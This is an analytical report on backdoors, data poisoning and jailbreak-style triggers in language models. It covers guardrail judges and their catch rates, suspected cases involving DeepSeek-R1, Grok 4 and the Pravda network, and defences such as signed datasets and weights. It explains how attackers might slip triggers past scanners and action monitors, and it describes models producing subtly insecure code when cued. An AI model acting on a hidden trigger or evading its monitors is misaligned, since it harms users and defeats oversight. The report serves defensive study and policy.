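Another model can examine each action before the harness carries it out. Boisvert and colleagues tried two lightweight guardrails on agents from the tampered surroundings. The guardrails lowered task success by at most about one percentage point, but the attacks still succeeded. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5 models as judges. The figures show the percentage of malicious actions each judge caught and the percentage of harmless actions it wrongly flagged.

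| Judge | Web: caught | Web: wrongly flagged | Customer service: caught | Customer service: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1 | 0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5 | 29.1 | 0 | 23.1 | 34.3 |

GPT-5 mini judged every action correctly on the web, but in customer service it missed every attack and flagged nine out of ten harmless actions. The full GPT-5 caught fewer attacks on the web than either of its smaller versions, so a more capable model is not always a better judge. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

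Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between the settings to context. Sending information to another service is often legitimate, so a judge needs the user's request and the agent's earlier actions to assess a particular case. Checking every action with a powerful model is also expensive.

Even a good judge may not stop a patient attacker. If the trigger appears in 20 separate sessions, a judge that catches 89 per cent of malicious actions has about a 90 per cent chance of missing at least one, assuming that its errors are independent. But the judge would probably catch the first attempt, and the attacker could not try again if someone investigated that alarm and took the model out of service.

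### Harm that looks like normal work

All these limits are weakest when the agent causes harm by doing its ordinary job slightly badly. A coding agent can insert a security flaw while editing only the files it was asked to edit, without contacting an unfamiliar server or needing extra permission. The sandbox confines the agent but not the flawed program, which is delivered as finished work and later runs elsewhere, perhaps with access to customers' data.

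*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which poisoned examples evade scanners that look for known patterns and teach code-completion models to recommend vulnerable code for particular programming tasks. AISLE cites a 2025 experiment that planted a working backdoor in a code model by poisoning about 20 of 450,000 samples.

Defenders then have to check the code the agent produces as well as its actions. They can test the code, scan it for vulnerabilities and have a person or an unrelated model review it before release. This takes time, and reviewers miss accidental flaws too. Review works best if the agent that writes the code cannot approve or deploy it, because the attacker must then get the flaw past a reviewer that does not share the backdoor.

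## Deployed models: incidents and suspected cases

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Several writers have claimed to find backdoors or poisoned training data in models that the public uses, but by December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed that any of the best-known cases was a malicious attack. Lesser-known cases may exist. The security company Vectra AI says in its guide *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst reports and surveys it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens.

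*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the developers of the Gaperon models deliberately trained harmless triggers into them and released the models to the public so that safety researchers would have something realistic to study.

### Jailbreaks in the training data

Two of the suspected cases involve "Pliny the Liberator", a security researcher who publishes jailbreak prompts on GitHub and X. The earlier one concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that a prompt mentioning Pliny's work made R1 drop its safeguards while the model was offline. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's GitHub repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Banerjee and Aarne cite this case as proof that attacks on AI integrity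 are "already occurring in the wild".

The evidence doesn't support such a firm claim. Figueroa and Pliny inferred what was in the training data from the model's behavior, without inspecting the data. Their prompt also openly asked for an unrestricted answer, and they don't report testing the same request without Pliny's name. An ordinary jailbreak that happened to mention Pliny would have looked the same, and HiddenLayer's *Exposing the Security Risks of DeepSeek-R1* found the model vulnerable to jailbreaks in general.

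A similar case, Pliny's jailbreak of Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5-Max, was a prompt injection, though some observers attributed it to poisoned training data. Pliny's explanation, quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, was that the prompt used the model's search tool to fetch instructions that Pliny had put online months earlier.

The same doubt applies to the better-known case of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Banerjee writes that xAI had trained it on X posts so full of Pliny's jailbreaks that Pliny's name alone was enough to remove its safeguards. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review from the days after the release, describes Pliny jailbreaking a version called Grok 4 Heavy with a short made-up command. A user pointed out that the model had looked at 77 websites before it answered. The reviewer presumed that it had searched for the command,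 found Pliny's site and followed what it read there. Another user soon reported that the command no longer worked.

The command in the review was not Pliny's name, so Banerjee may have meant a different episode. Still, live search caused other odd behaviour in Grok 4 at the time. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, xAI explained that when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

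*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* reported in July 2025 that Grok 4 often answered dangerous requests without a jailbreak. If a model complies that readily, its compliance after seeing a particular name is weak evidence of a trigger. None of these accounts includes a proper test, which would switch search off and compare the same requests with Pliny's name, with somebody else's name and with no name.

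If Grok 4 did learn the rule from its training data, it could have done so without anyone intending it. Pliny posts jailbreaks for people to read and use. A model that trains on enough of them could learn to associate the name with unrestricted answers, because training teaches it to predict the text regardless of the author's purpose. Banerjee regards the case as an accident and knows of no evidence that Pliny has been poisoning public repositories on purpose. An accident would still matter, because ordinary posts would have passed every step from access to activation in a commercial model, and anyone who learned the name could have exploited the result.

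Another suspected case concerns a model's loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4. By xAI's account, the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, the behavior came from a bad inference rather than a planted loyalty. xAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, which could suppress a trained disposition but would not remove it from the weights.

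### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

The most carefully measured case comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran the full open-weight model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the results.

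The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of its standing instructions. The versions differed only in details irrelevant to the task, such as the type and location of the organisation the code was for. The model attempted each task five times under each version, producing 30,250 answers, or 250 per version. Another language model then scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

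Without any such details, 19 per cent of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of the cases where R1 refused, it first drew up a detailed plan for the task.

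The Tibet figure, 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, is weak evidence by itself. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time, so three or four of the 120 comparisons would look this striking even if the wording had no effect. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because the effects were strongest for subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. But CrowdStrike published figures for only a few of the 121 versions, so outsiders can't check how consistent the pattern is. Mistakes by the scoring model are less of a concern, because it agreed with a human reviewer on about 91 per cent of 85 answers, and random mistakes would tend to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

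In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes several approaches that failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's result, including much more pointed political wording. In one experiment, however, about 85 per cent of the code counted as vulnerable even without political wording, which left little room for an increase. The replicators counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable, whereas CrowdStrike did not publish its cut-off. They also had no security background and warn that their approach may be at fault. Their failure is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent.

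If the effect is real, it outwardly resembles a backdoor, since the code gets worse when a cue appears. CrowdStrike nevertheless thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code, though it lacks the information to be sure. It suggests the worse code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities. That association might then affect unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment.

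The details mostly favour CrowdStrike's explanation. A saboteur would want working software with a hidden weakness, but some of the flawed code was not even valid. A website that R1 built for a Uyghur group left its administration page open to anyone, which is easy to notice, and the refusals were even easier to notice. The small size of the effect is not evidence against sabotage, though, because a careful saboteur would also want an increase that is hard to detect.

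Other research confirms that R1 treats Chinese politics differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers with those of mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics and 100 about American ones. R1 stood out only on the Chinese questions. A copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not stand out on either set, so investigators need to record which copy they tested. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal workings of different models and found a feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both an R1 model and Alibaba's Qwen3. If suppressing that feature also made R1's code safer, the case that the unsafe code is a side effect would be much stronger.

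Whatever its cause, the bias can spread to other models. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers, often showed more extreme biases than R1. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists earlier CrowdStrike results as an AI incident involving indirect harm. It describes an experiment and the damage that insecure code could do, but identifies no user who suffered such damage.

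### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that have published millions of articles in a form that suits AI companies' web crawlers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported testing ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time, according to the audit text in the AI Incident Database. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

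In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots made false claims in 5 per cent of answers, a much lower figure than NewsGuard's. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* adds that 8 per cent of the answers referred to a Pravda site, mostly to debunk it. The references clustered on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The researchers call these gaps data voids, and a chatbot that looks for information on such a subject may find little except propaganda. Their study was small and used different questions from NewsGuard's, so it does not show that NewsGuard miscounted. NewsGuard did not release its prompts, as Banerjee points out, so nobody can settle the difference by repeating its audit.

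Neither figure measures the effect of training data. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *Additional methodological details appendix for “LLMs grooming or data voids?”*, explain that every chatbot they audited could search the web and determined automatically when to do so. The ten chatbots NewsGuard tested also included a search product, Perplexity's answer engine. A claim learned in training stays in the model's weights, while an article found by searching affects answers only as long as the search returns it.

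How quickly a chatbot repeats planted text can help show whether the text came from training data or web search. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters on a personal website. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later, far too soon for their developers to have trained and released new models. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the ranking through web search.

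Data voids do not rule out deliberate manipulation, since a propagandist can fill one on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) refers to earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems and others to falsehoods that had spread widely. Even a deliberate campaign may affect only what chatbots find when they search.

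The Pravda network's claims could plausibly enter training data through Wikipedia, even if a developer excluded the network's own sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited those sites. To measure any effect, researchers would have to question models with search switched off and compare models from before and after the stories appeared. A positive result would be evidence of successful propaganda, but not of a backdoor unless the model repeated the claims only when a particular cue was present.

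### Malicious files and PoisonGPT

Attackers put malicious files on model-sharing sites, but these files usually contain ordinary malware, not backdoors trained into the model. Vectra AI, for example, mentions malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer warns of a related danger with DeepSeek-R1, whose users may turn on a setting that lets a downloaded model run code supplied with it.

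Malware hidden in a model file is the easier choice for most attackers. It needs no training, and it can start stealing passwords as soon as the victim opens the file, whereas a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. The number of malicious files on a site is therefore a poor guide to the number of backdoored models. Keeping only the model's weights, in a format that cannot hold code, removes this kind of malware but not a backdoor in the weights.

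In PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, researchers edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it gave a false answer on a chosen fact but stayed accurate on other subjects. Lakera's *Training Data Poisoning* gives the example of a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The experiment showed that a distributor can tamper with a model in a way that general benchmarks would probably miss.

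The researchers made PoisonGPT with a tool that edits weights directly, although Lakera presents PoisonGPT as a case of data poisoning. The result is therefore not evidence that an outsider could get poisoned text into a training set or teach a model anything with it. Anyone who asked about that fact could see the false answer, so it had no secret trigger. PoisonGPT was a proof of concept that involved no harmful action and had no known victim.

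### What missing cases can prove

Attackers may have rarely tried to plant triggers, tried and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing. Banerjee warns of survivorship bias in the history of sabotage. The public hears least about the most successful operations, because victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to advertise them. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, but it was eventually discovered.

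How much the silence proves depends on how likely a successful attack is to become public. If each attack has a probability d of having done so by now, independently of the others, the chance that k attacks have all stayed hidden is

(1 − d)ᵏ.

The values of d below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Chance that a single attack stays hidden | Attacks needed before complete silence has less than a 5 per cent chance |
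|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 5 |
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 299 |

The absence of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence against a wave of conspicuous attacks, but it doesn't rule out one or two quiet ones. A word that made a popular chatbot drop its safeguards would probably spread on social media within days, as Pliny's prompts do. A slight increase in security flaws in one organisation's software might never attract attention, and a trigger that nobody has activated has not yet caused any harm to notice. But the absence of confirmed cases is not evidence that hidden attacks exist, since there would also be none if nobody had tried. It would be more informative if inspectors regularly searched widely used models with detectors of known accuracy and still found nothing.

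### What investigators would need

To show that a deployed model has a trigger, investigators need a fixed copy of it, with known instructions and search switched off. They can then compare many of its responses to the suspected cue, to similar harmless cues and to prompts with no cue. This could show that the trigger exists, but not that anyone planted it, because models also learn shortcuts by accident.

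Tracing the behaviour's origin requires the developer's records. Versions of the model saved during training would show when the behaviour first appeared, which narrows the search for the documents responsible. The strongest test would be to repeat that part of the training without those documents and see whether the behaviour disappears. This may be affordable for a short fine-tuning run, but rarely for pretraining. Examining the model's internal workings may not be a substitute for retraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests that triggers from pretraining may work through a model's normal components, in which case investigators would find no separate backdoor component.

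Investigators would then have to find out who supplied the documents and why. Banerjee recommends that developers keep cryptographically signed records of how they trained a model and on what data, with checks at each stage. Such records could show that a particular web page entered the training set, or that someone had swapped the finished weights, but not what the page's author intended. A repository of jailbreaks looks the same whether its owner meant to poison a model or to entertain other users, so proof of an attack would have to come from other evidence, such as private messages, payments or a stolen account. Outsiders can run the first tests on an open-weight model like DeepSeek-R1, but they usually depend on the developer for the training data and access logs.

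## Official guidance and company practice: protecting data, training and weights

Developers can keep trustworthy records only if they protect their data and models from secret changes, and the same protections make it harder to plant a trigger. Governments and think tanks have recommended many such controls. Companies have promised fewer, and outsiders have little evidence of which ones are in use.

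### Hashes, signatures and logs

A file's cryptographic hash, written H(file), is often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Comparing hashes fails if an attacker can replace the recorded hash along with the file. A digital signature solves that problem. The developer keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and computes

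σ = Sign(private key, H(file)).

Anyone can use the public key to check the signature σ against the file. The check succeeds only if the file is identical to the one the developer signed, so an attacker who wants an altered file to pass would have to steal the private key or trick its owner into signing that file.

Hashes can also protect a log of changes. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the one before it,

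hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

so altering an old entry changes every later hash. An administrator with the only copy could recompute the whole chain, which is why somebody else should hold a copy of the latest hash.

The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend all three tools in *AI Data Security* (2025). They advise organisations to sign each original dataset, to have whoever changes it sign the new version, and to keep a signed record that people can add to but not edit. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise aborting the run and auditing the data.

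Banerjee and Aarne would also require more than one person to approve changes to datasets and filters. They suggest planting samples that a filter should catch, to find out whether someone has weakened it. They want developers to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, because of the risk of subliminal learning.

Training is harder to protect than a stored file because the weights change at every step and so have no fixed hash. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights, the data batch and the random seeds at each step, but they expect storage to be a major obstacle. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 2 terabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Occasional snapshots need much less storage but don't record the weights at the steps in between. An auditor can't repeat the training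 and compare hashes, since two runs on the same data normally produce slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for research into training that others can reproduce exactly.

### A swapped model and a poisoned page

Suppose a developer has tested a model and approved it for release. Two employees sign its hash, and a separate system stores the signed record. An intruder then replaces the file on the company's servers with a poisoned model of the same size and format. The replacement answers ordinary questions well, so users would notice nothing. When a server next loads the file, it computes the hash, which doesn't match the signed record, so the server does not run the model. The developer restores the approved copy and uses the access logs to find out which account made the change.

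This check works only if the intruder doesn't control the software that runs it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating it while the model is in service, ideally enforced by hardware, because an intruder could also make the swap after loading. They point out that an attacker could instead put a trigger in the model's standing instructions, so those need checking too. Customers of an online service can't compute the hash themselves, so they would need the provider to prove which model and instructions are in use.

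The same controls would miss a different attack, in which an outsider publishes poisoned text on a website and the developer's crawler collects it. The text passes the filters, and the developer hashes and signs the dataset. Every later check succeeds because nobody has altered the data since. The developer trains a model on it, approves the result and signs the weights. The deployed model matches the approved one exactly, including the trigger.

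Signing the data still has some value if someone later discovers the trigger, because the records can show where the text came from and which other models were trained on it.

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to a model's weights as a lower priority than poisoned data because the crude changes they consider, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, are easy to detect. Microsoft's later study of small, targeted changes suggests that this priority is too low. A hash recorded at approval would reveal any later change to the weights, however small, but not a change made before approval.

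### Rerunning the training data

A signed dataset would let a developer try Banerjee's idea of running all the training data through the finished model. If the model misbehaved and set off an alarm, the developer would find both the hidden behaviour and the text that triggered it.

Having a model read and respond to every pretraining document takes a lot of computation, but it is feasible for a developer with the resources for the original training. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND calculations, while reading the same tokens once takes about 2ND, or a third as many. If the model also wrote a 200-token response to every 1,000-token document, the total would rise to 2.4ND, or 40 per cent of the pretraining calculations. Generating text uses processors less efficiently than reading it, so the share of processor time would probably be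 higher.

The test can work even if the trigger is unreliable. If m documents contain the cue and each has an independent chance q of setting off the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

With 250 documents and a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success is over 99 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the model responds to the cue in a web page as it would in use. A trigger that works only when an agent has certain tools might do nothing in this test. A poisoned document may also contain an example of the harmful response, which the model could copy. To avoid this, testers would have to cut the document off after the cue and before the response, without knowing where either is. Trying several stopping points would multiply the computation needed.

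The proposal also depends on a complete record of the data. An insider could defeat it by deleting the poisoned examples after training, so the developer has to secure the record before training starts. The test would miss triggers that an attacker added by editing the weights, as well as inferred triggers. Finally, the monitor must recognise the harmful behaviour. Banerjee thinks this may be manageable because only a few hidden behaviours are truly dangerous, but one of them, writing slightly less secure code, is very hard to spot in a single response. Banerjee reports no trial of the idea and doubts that companies would use it by default.

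### Government guidance and European law

The 2025 guidance makes recommendations, mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. For data crawled from the web, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting a piece of information only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This rule could stop an attacker with one site, but it would also discard much useful text that appears only once, and a network of coordinated sites could get around it. The NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it.

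Some of the guidance is poorly suited to triggers. The agencies suggest adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple trigger hardly depended on the amount of clean data. The agencies also write that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to indicate an attack than a gradual one, but a dormant trigger causes neither kind of change.

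They also recommend that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their models and datasets are free from known compromised data. A supplier who had unknowingly trained on poisoned text could still sign such a certificate honestly, because it covers only data known to be compromised.

The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, including some used in recruitment and credit scoring, to have measures against data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components "where appropriate". A separate rule requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity, but doesn't mention poisoning by name. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models commit to defending against insiders as well as outsiders. The code's main security commitment covers unauthorised release, access and theft. Preventing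 unauthorised access also helps to prevent tampering, but it doesn't stop a developer from collecting poisoned text from the public web.

### Proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies won't do enough on their own, partly because many of these controls slow researchers down. They make four recommendations to the US government.

First, it should pay for trial attacks. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on copies of those systems. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year, and by the third the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to test attacks on pretraining, because the poison would have to survive the whole development process. The exercises might therefore reveal little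 about pretraining attacks, the only route open to any outsider.

Their second recommendation is a voluntary security standard from NIST with three levels, each designed for a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Ordinary operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 | Up to $10 million |
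| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 | Approaching $1 billion |

NIST would write the first level first, and the third would have to wait for technology that doesn't exist yet. This order is practical, but it would leave until last the protection against the strongest of the states that Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely attackers.

They also want a centre where AI companies and security agencies can exchange information about attacks. They would extend the White House's existing proposal for such a centre, meant for critical infrastructure, to AI developers, and give legal protection to companies that worry about breaking competition law by sharing such details. Finally, they recommend funding research on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

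*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), objects to relying on agencies like these because they belong to the executive branch, which also buys AI, grants export licences for chips and enforces competition law. Officials therefore have a reason to check whether a model is secretly loyal to China or to an AI company, but less reason to check whether it is loyal to them. FAI doesn't claim that any official has tried to plant such a loyalty. It proposes that Congress set up an independent evaluator, perhaps inside its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The evaluator would also need extensive access. In an experiment FAI cites, auditors found a model's hidden goal only when they had its weights and training data.

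### What companies have promised

Companies have published more about preventing theft than about preventing tampering, and the two need partly different controls. When Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it reported that two people had to authorise access to the weights and that it limited how fast data could leave its systems. The two-person rule could also prevent someone from swapping in a poisoned model, provided it covers changing the weights as well as reading them. The limit on outgoing data would not stop an intruder from bringing a poisoned model in. Anthropic's own account of these controls is weaker evidence than an outside test.

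In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies have committed to setting minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hiring an outside auditor to check that their models are safe, according to a Russian state outlet's report on a White House statement, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, 2026).

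In early December it was still unclear whether those standards would cover tampering. "Internal controls" could mean signed weights, protected logs and two-person approval, or little more than a procedure for approving releases. The audits will help against triggers only if auditors can see training and deployment records. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells this kind of assessment and could gain business from stricter rules.

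### Chinese open-weight models

A company that downloads a model has to rely on whatever the model's developer did to protect the data and training. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that these models may differ from others in ways that ordinary tests do not detect (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

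House lawmakers make 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026) outlines in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. Under these proposals, the government would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, test Chinese models systematically and support American open-weight alternatives. It would also set a standard for recording where models come from and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the ban on federal use would allow a few exceptions.

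The case for better records of which base models products use is strong. According to Bot Mutiny, the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the base model. Customers who don't know which base model a product uses can't compare the product's model with the original, or respond if someone finds a trigger in the original.

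The evidence for hidden triggers is much weaker. The committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This matches CrowdStrike's findings on DeepSeek-R1, which CrowdStrike thought were probably a side effect of political training. The committees also cite a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can carry out advanced cyberattacks. Largely removing its safeguards would cost about $4,400. That is a serious risk, but it comes from people who misuse the model on purpose. In a September 2026 advisory that the committees draw on, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models, which is separate from planting triggers. The committees' report has a classified annex, so they may have evidence that outsiders can't assess.

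The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. But DoorDash, one of the companies they investigated, told them that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. It said it could move most other uses to a different model almost immediately.

DoorDash, Airbnb and Cursor's developer did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Twelve days after the report appeared, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

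A ban would protect federal systems from any trigger that a Chinese developer planted, but not from an American model that learned one from poisoned web pages or an intruder who replaced an approved model. Record-keeping and systematic testing would help with more of these risks if the government applied them to every supplier.
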